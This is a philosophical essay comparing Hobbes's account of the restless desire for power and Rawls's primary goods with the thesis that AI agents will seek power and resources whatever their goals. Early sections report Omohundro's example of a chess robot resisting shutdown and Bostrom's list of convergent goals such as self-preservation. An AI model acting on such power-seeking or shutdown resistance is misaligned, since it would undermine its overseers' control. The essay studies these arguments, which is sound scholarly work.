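# Hobbes on power, Rawls on primary goods, and the claim that AI agents will seek power

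## Goods and powers that serve any end

An all-purpose means is something useful for a very wide range of ends, such as money, liberty or political office. Because such means exist, we can sometimes predict what people will want without knowing their ultimate goals. Thomas Hobbes used this idea in *Leviathan* (1651) to explain why people never stop seeking power, and John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to decide what a just society should divide among its members. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), reasoned similarly about AI agents, which are systems that choose their actions to bring about some goal. They concluded that such agents would tend to protect themselves and gather resources almost whatever their goals were.

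The three claims are clearly similar, but it is easy to overrate the similarity. If they rest on one argument, an objection to Hobbes may also count against Bostrom, and people who study AI can draw on several centuries of debate over *Leviathan*. Applying objections to one claim against another would be a mistake if the claims only sound alike.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to attain another goal. Suppose a violinist wants to play the late Beethoven quartets well, and a farmer wants to keep the family's land in good condition and hand it on. Neither cares about money for its own sake, but both want it because it can buy the violinist a better instrument and some hours free from teaching, and can buy the farmer seed and drainage and help the farm survive a bad harvest. A stranger who knew neither person's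 final goal could still guess that each would pick up a banknote lying in the road.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, or both for a single agent. A miser, for example, wants money for its own sake. Survival is a more important example. Most people place some final value on staying alive, as Bostrom observes, but a designer could build an artificial agent that placed none on it. That agent would still often have a reason to stay in existence, because it could then do more to achieve whatever goal it did have.

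An instrumental goal also need not feel like an urge. Bostrom makes this point in objecting to Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug. He gives the example of filing a tax return. People with very different lives share this goal because filing spares them trouble that would get in the way of most of their other plans, but nobody would say that human beings have a drive to fill in tax forms. Omohundro himself used "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

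### The three claims

Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote in a time of civil war. He fled from England to Paris in 1640, as religious and political tension rose, and stayed there until *Leviathan* came out. The book argues for a sovereign, a person or assembly with enough authority to keep everyone else at peace. Hobbes thought that people without one would live in continual violence, and his claim about power helps explain why. He defines a person's power as their present means to obtain some future apparent good. These means include strength, riches, friends and reputation. He holds that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", largely because nobody can be sure of keeping what he has without getting more.

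Rawls (1921–2002), an American philosopher, asked a different question, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes as whether fair principles of cooperation could organize a society in a way that people would stably accept. The members of a modern society disagree about religion and about what makes a life worth living, so the principles cannot start from one group's answer. Rawls starts from what he calls primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He supposes that a rational person wants these whatever else he wants, and would rather have more of them than less. He needs this assumption because he asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own ends, and people in that position need some basis for choosing.

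Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals will share certain instrumental goals, because attaining these would make almost any final goal more likely to be achieved. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had already illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess.

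In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) notes that the concept of power has little explicit role in Omohundro or Bostrom and that later researchers made it prominent. Power is a natural heading for the goods discussed here, because an agent that survives, has resources and is well informed is better able to get what it aims at, whatever that is. This ability is roughly what the later researchers mean by power, and it is also close to what Hobbes meant.

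### How one can reason without knowing the ends

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), sets out the form of reasoning behind such claims. It starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. To adapt Sharadin's illustration, I have an instrumental reason to put up my umbrella if I want to stay dry and the umbrella works. If it is full of holes, or if I would like to get wet, I no longer have that reason.

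Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Sharadin argues that even if agents' goals could be anything, and their reasons depend on their goals, we can still say something general about what they have reason to do. Sharadin's example is a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent has a reason to press it, and to keep pressing, and we can know this without knowing any of the goals. For each of the three claims, the substantive question is whether anything in the real world is enough like this imaginary button. The candidates are money, liberty, the obedience of other people, and a large supply of energy and matter.

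We can predict that an agent will do what it has reason to do only if we expect it to see how the means serves its goal and to act accordingly. Tarsney assumes only that the agent is minimally rational about means. Bostrom adds that such predictions become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the reasons it has.

It may still look odd that ignorance of someone's goals could yield a forecast. A small calculation helps. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. Behind the left door is outcome A. Behind the right door is a free choice between B and C. The observer knows nothing about the agent's tastes and so treats every ranking of the three outcomes as equally likely. Leaving ties aside, there are six rankings:

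- A comes first in two of them, and the agent goes left.
- B or C comes first in the other four, and the agent goes right.

The observer should bet two to one on the right-hand door, though he has learned nothing about whether the agent likes B. Tarsney treats the general case similarly. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent values it, and represents our ignorance by supposing that the function is random, with no outcome favored in advance. In the basic version of his idea, a goal is convergent if an agent with random goals of this kind would be more likely than not to pursue it. This reasoning depends on the assumption that no outcome is favored, and the goals of real people and machines are not drawn at random. An observer who knew that most agents of this sort were fond of A would bet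 on the other door.

The arguments of Hobbes, Rawls and Bostrom all involve ignorance of ends, but they differ in who is ignorant and why. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes the passions, such as desire, fear and hope, which are the same in everyone, from their objects, which vary with constitution and upbringing and are easy to hide. A man who governs a whole nation therefore cannot learn his subjects' ends one at a time, and Hobbes advises him to look into himself for what is common to mankind. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their place in society and their plans of life so that they cannot tilt the principles in their own favor. His argument does not require anyone to actually be in that state. Bostrom wants to predict what a machine will do when its goals are unknown and may be stranger than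 any human's, and he warns against Hobbes's method of looking at ourselves and generalizing.

Sharadin lists five earlier uses of Bostrom's form of reasoning, one of which is Rawls's account of primary goods. Immanuel Kant, on a common reading, argued that limited creatures like us will sometimes need help, whatever we are trying to do, and so have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent has reason to value its own capacity for having goals. Mark Schroeder holds that all reasons for action come from what the agent wants, and explains how moral reasons could still apply to everyone by suggesting that some actions might promote an agent's goals whatever they are. Epistemic instrumentalists say that we ought to believe what the evidence supports because doing so is useful for nearly any purpose. Sharadin grants that all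 five uses are controversial, and remarks that they led to welcome conclusions, whereas Bostrom's is alarming. Hobbes is not on the list, but he would have been an interesting addition because his conclusion is less comforting than those five.

### Three senses of "precedent"

Someone who calls Hobbes or Rawls a precedent for the claim about AI might mean that he reached the same conclusion, used the same argument, or influenced the people who made the claim. Some of these can be true while others are false.

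Hobbes's conclusion looks much closer than Rawls's to the claim that AI agents will seek power. He says that people seek power all their lives, and many writers on AI now say something similar of machines. But this agreement means little until we know the reasons behind it. If people seek power because evolution rewarded those who did, or because a competitive culture teaches them to, we could not infer anything from that about a machine with a different history. Carlsmith (2022) answers this objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by saying that the argument rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on how human beings behave. How much Hobbes supports the case for AI therefore depends on how far he explains the restless desire for power by its usefulness, and how far by facts about people.

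Rawls starts from a premise very close to Bostrom's, that certain things are useful whatever one's ends are, but he reaches a quite different conclusion. He wants a list of things that citizens with different ideals could all accept as a measure of how well off each of them is, so that they can argue about fair shares. He is not predicting that anyone will grab liberty or wealth.

There is little evidence that Hobbes or Rawls influenced Omohundro or Bostrom. Bostrom credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers and compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's references include neither Hobbes nor Rawls. In his talk, Omohundro builds on the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of microeconomics that he traces to John von Neumann, and on the pressure that competitors put on irrational behavior in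 markets and in evolution. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applies Hobbes's psychology directly to machines. It quotes his line about power after power and finds that little changes when the subject is reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. But it appeared years after Omohundro and Bostrom had written, so it is evidence only that a reader can see the likeness.

The link is weak even between Hobbes and Rawls. Rawls took Locke, Rousseau and Kant as definitive of the social contract tradition, and in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* he set Hobbes aside, remarking that *Leviathan* "raises special problems". He traced the idea of the good behind his primary goods to Aristotle. Missing citations do not prove much, because an idea this simple can spread through textbooks, though I would guess that several people thought of it independently. As far as the texts show,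 the AI argument grew out of economics and decision theory, and philosophers noticed its similarity to older ideas afterwards.

The shared form alone doesn't settle whether Hobbes, Rawls and Bostrom are making the same argument, because each fills it in differently. Hobbes writes about all mankind, Rawls about rational persons who share a society, and Bostrom about almost any intelligent agent with almost any goal. They may also differ about whether ends last. A person who expects to want new things next year has a different reason to save money than an agent with one fixed goal that is still far off.

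An agent may not seek everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He would like a monthly salary, which raises the question of how much of an all-purpose means an agent will seek before it has enough. Some of these means are also easier to share than others. The violinist can have a good income without making the farmer poor, but they cannot both command the same army, and Hobbes thought that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both enjoy it.

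## Hobbes on why people seek more power without end

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes presents his claim that people have a restless desire for power as a conclusion, beginning the sentence with "So that". Some of the premises are in the lines just before it. The others are in chapter 6, where he explains what people call good, and chapter 10, where he explains what he means by power.

### From desire to power

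In chapter 6, Hobbes treats desires as small motions in the body, toward some things and away from others. People have a few desires from birth, such as the desire for food, and acquire the rest by trying things. Because bodies differ and keep changing, there is almost nothing that everybody wants. Hobbes infers that "good" has no fixed object either, since each of us calls good whatever we desire. The things themselves contain no common rule of good and evil. He also separates what is good as an end, which he calls delightful, from what is good as a means, which he calls profitable. This is nearly the distinction between final and instrumental goals.

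In chapter 10, Hobbes defines a person's power as their present means to some future apparent good, whatever that good may be. This definition lets him say more about what people in general will pursue. When we deliberate, we consider a chain of consequences, but hardly anyone can see to the end of it. Hobbes calls the whole chain an apparent good if the good in it outweighs the evil as far as we can see. Power is therefore the ability to get what one thinks is worth having, so a foolish person can have as much of it as a wise one.

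Natural power is the eminence of someone's bodily or mental faculties, such as extraordinary strength, good looks, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers are things that people acquire through their natural powers or by luck, and can use to acquire more. Hobbes names riches, reputation, friends and good luck itself. He then goes through many particular cases, most of which depend on how other people respond:

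- Riches are power if their owner is generous, because generosity brings friends and servants. A rich miser has nobody to defend him, and his money only attracts envy.
- A reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection gather round anyone who has it.
- Success is power, because others take the successful person to be wise or lucky and so fear him or rely on him.
- Scientific knowledge is only a small power, because few people know enough to recognize it in anyone else.

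The greatest human power is the combined power of many people, in a state or a faction.

Hobbes adds that power increases as it proceeds, like fame, or like a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. This fits his account of instrumental powers, such as riches and friends, as means of getting more power. Someone who already has some will find it easier to get more. But a contented person might still stop, because the ease of getting more is not in itself a reason to do so.

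In chapter 11, Hobbes explains why people keep seeking power. He rejects the old moral philosophers' idea of a greatest good in which a mind could rest satisfied. People want things for as long as they live, and their happiness, or "felicity", is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next. Each person wants more than a moment's enjoyment and tries "to assure for ever, the way of his future desire", including desires he does not have yet. People therefore try both to get a contented life and to secure it. They differ only in how they go about it, partly because their passions differ and partly because they disagree about what causes what.

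Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A living person always has some further desire, and wants to be able to satisfy later desires as well as present ones.
2. Power is the present means to whatever a person may come to desire.
3. Everyone therefore wants power, and wants to be sure of keeping it.
4. Nobody can be sure of keeping the power he has without acquiring more.
5. Everyone therefore goes on seeking more power for as long as he lives.

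The first three steps explain why people want power, but only the fourth explains why they never have enough. Hobbes writes that the cause is "not always" that someone hopes for a more intense delight than he has already attained, or that he cannot be content with a moderate power. He accepts that both happen, but his argument does not depend on either. A person with modest tastes and no ambition would still need more power to protect what he has.

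An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A family's granary holds all the food it will ever want, but each year there is a one in ten chance that raiders will take the grain. The family's chance of still having the grain after twenty years is about 12 percent. A wall that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to about 36 percent. If friendly neighbors then bring the yearly risk down to one in a hundred, the chance rises to about 82 percent. The family has acquired fortifications and allies, both of which Hobbes counts as power, without ever wanting more grain, and it still can't be certain of keeping what it has.

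Hobbes's own example is kings, who have more power than anyone else but still work to secure it, at home by laws and abroad by wars. This suggests that people do not seek power only because they lack it. Once kings have secured their power, Hobbes says, a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and some want admiration for their skill in an art. These later desires support his claim about desire better than his claim about power, because a king who wants pleasure still wants something, but it is not obviously more power.

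Hobbes also mentions people who do not behave like his kings. Those who love ease and sensual pleasure tend to obey a common power, and so give up the protection they might have had from their own efforts. Fear of death and wounds has the same effect, and so does a desire for knowledge, because study takes leisure and leisure requires someone else's protection. Poor but hardy men, and men who want military command, tend to stir up trouble instead. Hobbes had made a stronger claim about pleasure-seekers in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), eleven years before *Leviathan*. He thought that people whose ends are food and ease live for the present, and so give less thought to the way to knowledge "or to other power". The first step of the argument holds weakly or not at all for such people, because they care little about satisfying their later desires.

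### From natural faculties to other people's support

Hobbes had a different idea of power in the earlier book. He identifies a person's power with the faculties of body and mind: the abilities to take nourishment, reproduce and move, together with knowledge. Riches, authority, friendship and good fortune are further powers that people acquire through these. Because one person's power hinders the effects of another's, he concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". He adds that equal powers destroy each other when they are opposed.

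Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes changed his view of power between this discussion and the chapter in *Leviathan*. The change is easy to miss because the two cover the same topics in much the same order and share many examples, so the earlier one can look like a rougher version of the later. On her account, in 1640 Hobbes counts riches and friends only as signs of a person's faculties or as channels through which the faculties work. When he argues that people are roughly equal in power, for instance, he compares their strength, wit and knowledge, not how many friends they have. He says that riches bring honor as signs of the power that acquired them. In *De Cive* (1642) he adds that associating with others gives nobody more reason to glory, because a man is worth only what he can do without relying on anyone else. Field notes that Hobbes mostly keeps the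 word "power" for the faculties themselves, whose excess over a rival's determines who gets his way.

By 1651 Hobbes counts anything that helps a person obtain an apparent good as a power in its own right, wherever it came from. In 1640 noble birth brought honor because it was a sign of the ancestors' power, but in *Leviathan* it does so because people from well-known families get help more easily. A person's worth has become "a thing dependent on the need and judgement of another". So if enough people wrongly think a man is formidable and defer to him, their mistake makes him powerful, because their deference lets him get a great deal done. Field concludes that all power in *Leviathan* is socially constituted, meaning it depends on how other people behave toward whoever has it. Even a real talent helps its owner only if others assist him, or at least do not get in his way.

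This bears on whether power can be an all-purpose means. The sociologist Barry Hindess objected that goods differ greatly in kind, that the means to them must differ just as much, and that Hobbes was therefore not justified in treating power as a single thing that people have more or less of. A gift for languages, a store of grain and a good lawyer do not seem to add up to a total. Field answers that other people's allegiance is close to a general means, because supporters who hope for favors in return will serve a person's ends, whatever they are, over a long period. She admits that the generality is imperfect, since a band of lawyers is no use in a street fight. But such gaps matter less to someone who wants to live securely for years and be free to pursue whatever he comes to want. Allegiance is probably the item on Hobbes's list most like Sharadin's magic button.

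Allegiance also explains why having power brings more power. If a woman has many friends, others will want to be her friends too, because she can help or hurt them. But people who joined her because others did will leave as soon as they suspect that the others are leaving. Field concludes that a person's power may fluctuate in ways they can't control. This lends some support to the fourth step of the argument, which Hobbes states in chapter 11 without much defense. If power consists largely of other people's opinions, nobody can store it safely, and the obvious way to keep supporters is to look stronger than before.

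Field probably overstates the contrast between the two books, because in *Leviathan* natural power is still the "eminence" of the faculties. Field takes this to mean that other people notice them. C. B. Macpherson, a Canadian political theorist who denied that Hobbes had changed his mind, took it to mean that they are superior to other people's. Hobbes says that the sciences are a small power because they are not eminent "and therefore" not acknowledged, which fits Field's reading. But he also writes of "extraordinary" strength, which fits Macpherson's, since strength can be extraordinary only by comparison. Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, takes a middle view that seems about right. He argues that nothing in the 1651 definition requires one person's gain to be another's loss, but that it generally turns out that way where people cannot trust one another.

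### What drives the desire

Commentators disagree about whether the five steps are Hobbes's whole explanation. Some think he relied on a love of superiority, others that he described the habits of a particular kind of society, and others that he had to assume a minority of aggressive people who make everyone else seek more power.

#### Glory

The best evidence that people want superiority for its own sake comes from *The Elements of Law*, where Hobbes defines glory as the mind's triumph at the thought of having more power than a rival. As people gain riches and honors, he says, their appetite grows, and when they have reached the top in one kind of power they take up another, "as long as in any kind they think themselves behind any other". His examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who fought as a gladiator. He then compares life to a race with no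 goal or prize except being foremost. To be overtaken continually is misery, to overtake the next runner continually is felicity, and to abandon the course is to die.

Some readers find the same psychology in *Leviathan*. W. G. Pogson Smith, in his introductory essay to the 1909 edition, wrote that for Hobbes nature has made man "desirous not of pleasure but of power", and that an appetite for power masters all the other passions. Read disagrees, and names Leo Strauss and Thomas Spragens as two interpreters who weigh glory differently than he does.

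The difficulty for this reading is that Hobbes rewrote the relevant definitions between the two books, and took the rival out of nearly all of them:

| Term | *The Elements of Law* (1640) | *Leviathan* (1651) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The faculties of body and mind, effective by their excess over another's | Present means to some future apparent good |
| Glory | Triumph at one's power above that of a rival | Joy at the thought of one's own power and ability |
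| Felicity | Continual delight in prospering and, in the image of the race, continually overtaking the next in front | Continual success in getting what one desires from time to time |
| Kindness to others | A sense of having power enough to help others as well as oneself | Desire of good to another |

Chapter 11 of Leviathan doesn't mention Nero and Commodus, but it does describe similar kings, who want to be admired for excellence in an art. These kings turn to art only after they have made themselves secure, and Hobbes mentions them alongside others who turn to ease. In 1640 Hobbes held that the fear of being behind anyone kept the appetite for power growing, but by 1651 he attributed its growth mostly to the need to secure what one has.

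Glory is still one of the three causes of quarrel in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where men fight over a word or a smile. But Read observes that in the same chapter Hobbes says people who try to destroy each other aim principally at their own conservation and only sometimes at their pleasure. Read also points out that if glory were always the most important good, most people would live miserably even in a peaceful state, without the thing they most wanted, because one person's glory is another's lack of it. Hobbes could hardly have believed that and still recommended peace as being in nearly everyone's interest. It is safer to say that glory is a strong final goal for some of Hobbes's people than that it explains why all of them seek power.

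#### A market society

Macpherson argued in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962) that Hobbes thought he was describing human nature but was really describing the England around him. First Things' *State of nature?* quotes him as saying that Hobbes found people's natural inclinations "by looking just below the surface of contemporary society".

LSU's *Notes on CB Macpherson, The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism*, a university course handout, sets out Macpherson's reasoning in order. Hobbes begins chapter 10 by defining power neutrally, as means to a future good, but by chapter 11 he is writing about power over other people. Macpherson wanted to know how Hobbes got from one to the other. He thought part of the answer lay in Hobbes's remark that a man's value is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. Hobbes says that a good general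 fetches a high price in wartime and an honest judge in peacetime, and that the buyer sets the price, not the seller. Macpherson took this to describe a market in which everyone's power is for sale.

Macpherson also thought that the market explains why, in Hobbes, even people content with what they have end up competing. This need not happen in what he called a status society. As *Possessive individualism* (2011) summarizes his model, custom there confines each group to one way of working and a certain scale of reward, so an ambitious man has few ways to bid for his neighbor's living. In a "possessive market society", land and labor are for sale and custom guarantees nobody an income, so he can bid for it, and a neighbor who does not seek more loses ground.

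The textual basis for this is thin. Carmichael (1983), in *C.B. Macpherson's "Hobbes"*, finds no direct evidence in *Leviathan* for Macpherson's premise that every person's power opposes every other's. Macpherson relies on the sentence about "excess" in *The Elements of Law*, but Carmichael notes that it concerns one man's power and another's, not each man's and everyone else's. If Field is right that Hobbes later changed his view, that sentence is poor evidence for *Leviathan* anyway. Carmichael also suspects that the argument is circular, because Macpherson seems to infer a universal market in power from universal opposition, and universal opposition from the market. Hobbes also never says that anyone sells his power. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, people show how highly they value a man by obeying him, asking for his help, imitating him and paying attention when he talks.

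On Macpherson's reading, only people in one kind of economy would desire power after power, and we could expect other agents to do so only if they faced similar competition.

#### Dominators and moderates

Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), kept Macpherson's division between people who want more and people who do not, but dropped his appeal to the market. Kavka called people who want to rule others for its own sake "dominators" and everyone else "moderates". Moderates seek more power because some people around them are dominators, and a moderate who doesn't gain more power may end up at a dominator's mercy.

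This reading rests on a passage in chapter 13, which *Hobbes on Power*, a selection for students, prints directly after the chapter on power. Hobbes writes there that "some" enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and carry their conquests further than their security requires. Because of them, "others" who would be content within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defense alone. The passage clearly supports Kavka, and later work suggests that the mechanism is plausible. In *War or peace?*, Vanderschraaf models individuals without a government who adjust their behavior as they learn from repeated dealings with one another. Whether they settle into peace or war depends on the starting conditions, but a small percentage of dominators can be enough to bring about Hobbes's war of all against all.

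Dominators make the moderates' position worse, but on Hobbes's account moderates would have reason to worry even without them. He introduces dominators with the words "Also because", after arguing that mutual distrust makes it reasonable to strike first. In chapter 11 he explains the desire for power without mentioning them. For this reason, Read gives distrust the larger role. Even people who sincerely want peace will keep arming if neither side can count on the other to disarm.

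#### A formal argument

F. S. McNeilly, in *The Anatomy of Leviathan* (1968), read *Leviathan* as a formal system whose propositions follow from its definitions and hold whatever people's actual motives are. He thought Hobbes portrayed people as selfish mainly in his earlier works. In his view, *Leviathan* includes their selfishness only as a cautious generalization from experience, and the argument does not depend on it. On this reading, people seek power because they have ends, whether those ends are noble or base.

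The revised definitions support McNeilly's reading. By 1651 Hobbes allows for plain benevolence, and a benevolent person needs power as much as anyone. A woman who wants only to feed her town's orphans will need money, a good reputation, friends on the council, and some assurance that she will still have them next winter. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book on Hobbes, Lechner cites McNeilly for the point that people can seek power from altruistic as well as selfish motives. The five steps also fit McNeilly's reading, since none of them mentions anyone's final goals.

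McNeilly's reading of Hobbes is therefore the closest to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, followed by Kavka's account of moderates. Moderates also want power only as a means, but they want ever more of it only because some of their neighbors pursue domination as a final goal.

Hobbes does not write as if his claims were true by definition, which is a problem for McNeilly's reading. He calls the desire for power a general inclination of all mankind, and in the introduction to *Leviathan* he asks readers to check what he says by looking into themselves. That would be pointless if the definitions settled the matter. McNeilly could reply that Hobbes hoped to persuade people as well as to prove something. But this would not explain the conquerors of chapter 13, who want power beyond any use they have for it.

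A more serious difficulty is the fourth step, that nobody can secure what he has without getting more. This is a claim about the circumstances in which people live, among others who might rob or desert them. It does not follow from the definition of power or from the idea of having ends, and it could be false elsewhere. A hermit on a well-stocked island, out of reach of raiders, would want the means to his ends but might already have enough. The formal part of the argument shows that people with almost any ends will want some power, but to show that they will want power without limit, Hobbes has to add that they are insecure and that more power is the remedy.

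People who love ease want security as much as kings do, but they get it by putting themselves under someone else's protection and giving up some of their own power. Hobbes mentions the scholar who submits to a ruler to have time to study. If the scholar is reasoning well, then people with almost any ends want dependable means to them, and gathering power for oneself is only one way to get those means.

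## Rawls on what a rational person wants whatever else he wants

Hobbes's scholar can get on with his studies because a ruler protects him. Rawls assumes that people live under laws and courts, and asks how a society should divide among its members the means they need for whatever they want to do. In *A Theory of Justice*, he calls these means primary goods. He later revised his account of them, but much of the literature refers to the 1971 version.

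### The list

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the chief primary goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth. Rawls adds self-respect later in the book. He calls all of these social goods because they depend directly on a society's "basic structure", meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions. Laws create a citizen's right to vote and a magistrate's authority, and the rules of property and taxation strongly influence who is rich. Health, vigor, intelligence and imagination also help with almost any plan, and Rawls calls them natural primary goods. Hospitals and schools affect how much of them people have, but a government cannot distribute them directly.

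Rawls uses "powers" more narrowly than Hobbes does. For Hobbes, any present means to a future good is power, so nearly everything on Rawls's list would count, including the natural goods. Rawls means the authority that comes with a position, such as a manager's authority over staff. He also leaves friends off his list, though Hobbes thought them a great source of power. Rawls values friendship, but he treats it as one of the ends in people's plans.

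Rawls describes the usefulness of these goods in several ways that are not equivalent. In one place he says that they normally have a use. In another he says that people who have more of them can generally expect to carry out their intentions more successfully. In a third he calls them "necessary means" whatever a person's ends are. A car is useful for many journeys but not necessary for most of them, and a traveler who needs a car may not need two. Rawls's argument relies on a further claim, that each person would prefer more of these goods to less. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* omits the passage about necessary means and ties the goods to what people need as free and equal citizens.

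### Choosing behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own ends. He calls this situation the original position and the people in it the parties. Anyone can take up the original position at any time by reasoning only from what the parties would know.

Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know their ends, their place in society, their talents, or whether they are cautious or fond of risk by temperament. They also do not know which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, and they know that people in their society need to cooperate and are able to.

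Without the veil, a landowner could hold out for principles that favor landowners, and a believer could hold out for public support of his church. Behind it, neither knows what to hold out for, so they have no basis for bargaining. Since everyone behind the veil reasons equally well from the same information, an argument that persuades one person will persuade the rest. Rawls therefore thinks we can study the agreement by asking what a single person, picked at random, would choose.

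The veil also creates a difficulty, because each party wants to advance his ends as far as he can but doesn't know what they are. Rawls argues that the parties don't have to guess. They know that they have some plan of life, and they assume that more primary goods would help them carry it out, which is enough for them to rank societies. A party choosing between a country with a compulsory religion and one with liberty of conscience doesn't know whether he would share the official faith, but he knows that the second country would let him practice whatever faith he turns out to have. In the preface, Rawls credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with objections to an early draft that made him add a theory of the good, and the idea of primary goods came out of that theory.

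Each party cares only about the size of his own share. Rawls compares them to players who each try to score as high as possible, without minding what the others score. They are free of envy, up to a point, and take no interest in one another's interests. They are unlike the runners in Hobbes's early comparison of life to a race, whose happiness consists in overtaking the person in front. But they need not be selfish. Rawls says near the start of *A Theory of Justice* that the parties are not egoists who care only for things like wealth, prestige and domination. A party wants income to pursue his ends without knowing what they are, and they might include giving most of the income away.

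Rawls argues that people in this position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as they can be. The second allows inequalities of income and authority only if they benefit the worst-off members of society and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Rawls calls the requirement about the worst off the difference principle. The first principle takes priority, so a government may not restrict people's basic liberties in exchange for higher incomes.

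### Comparing shares without measuring happiness

To apply the difference principle, people must be able to tell who is worst off, and Rawls wants a standard for this that all citizens can recognize and use. The obvious test would be how happy people are, or how far they have got what they want. Utilitarians, who hold that a society should make total or average satisfaction as large as possible, have to measure each person's satisfaction in numbers that can be compared between people, so that they can tell whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Rawls does not think this impossible, but he doubts that citizens could agree on how to do it.

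Rawls compares people by an index of the primary goods they can expect. Suppose two sisters have the same rights and the same income. One likes walking in the hills and has everything she wants. The other longs to restore old aircraft and can't afford the parts. The second sister is worse off if we measure satisfaction, but the two are equal by Rawls's index. He expects such cases to be raised as an objection, and he accepts the result. He does not measure the satisfaction people get from using their rights and opportunities, because he assumes they can fit their aims to their situation. The index amounts to an agreement to compare people only by things they would all prefer to have more of.

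Scanlon notes in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* that besides a list of goods that everyone has reason to want, Rawls needs at least a rough ranking of bundles of those goods that it would be rational for anyone to accept, whatever his ends. Someone might have a higher income than his neighbor but less authority at work, and people with different plans could disagree about which of the two is better off.

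Rawls makes the problem smaller in two ways. Everyone has the same basic liberties, so liberty need not be weighed against money. And the difference principle requires exact weights only for the worst-off group, since it is usually clear that the others are better off. To find the weights, he asks which combination of goods it would be rational for a typical member of that group to prefer, and he admits that this relies on intuition. *Rawls's Instrumentalism* is right that maximizing a primary good is a fairly clear idea because these goods are publicly quantifiable, at least in general terms. This is true of wages and voting rights, but hardly of self-respect.

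### The thin theory of the good

Rawls uses what he calls the thin theory of the good to explain why rational people want these goods. The theory is thin because it does not use principles of justice. The parties need the list of primary goods before they can choose any principles, so it would be circular to say that people want liberty because they are entitled to it. After the parties have chosen, Rawls can use the principles in a "full" theory, which covers such things as what makes someone a good person.

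On the thin theory, something is good for a person if it has the properties that it is rational for him to want in it, given a rational plan of life. Such a plan is not a timetable for the next fifty years. Rawls describes it as a hierarchy, with general aims at the top and details that a person fills in as he goes along. We know now that we shall want to eat next month, but we can leave the choice of dishes until we have seen the menu. Principles of rational choice help us to compare one plan with another:

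- **Effective means.** Achieve a given aim at the least cost, or achieve as much of it as possible with given means.
- **Inclusiveness.** Prefer a plan that achieves everything another would and at least one thing more. If you can do in Paris all that you want to do in Rome, and other things besides, go to Paris.
- **Greater likelihood.** When two plans have roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of them a better chance and none of them a worse one.
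- **Postponement.** If you may later want either of two things and are not sure which, plan so as to keep both open.

These principles often don't determine which of two plans is better, because neither plan includes the other or because each is more likely to achieve a different aim. A person then has to decide how much he wants each thing. Following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Rawls says the best plan for someone is the one he would choose after careful reflection if he knew all the relevant facts and could accurately imagine the consequences.

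Rawls does not derive each good on his list from the principles, saying that the claims of these goods "seem evident enough". The derivation is easy to supply for money, at least. Suppose that a student may become a doctor or join her family's boatyard, and that an aunt offers her either a sum of money or a prepaid place at a medical school that costs the same. The principle of postponement favors the money, because she could spend it on either career. If the aunt then offers a larger sum on the same terms, the principle of inclusiveness favors taking it, because she could do everything the smaller sum allowed and more. The extra money would also see her through a bad year, which makes success more likely in either career. Under the principle of effective means, she should spend the money well once she has chosen a career. This assumes that other things are equal, and she might reconsider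 if the larger sum came with conditions.

Freedom to choose an occupation helps the student as the money does, by keeping both careers open. The argument is harder to make for the powers of office, because holding office takes time that a person may need for other plans.

Rawls says that the principles of choice together make it rational to prefer greater means for realizing our aims and to develop wider interests. He raises an objection to the second claim. A man with few interests may say that he loses nothing by not acquiring more, because he cannot miss the satisfaction of desires he never has. Rawls gives two replies.

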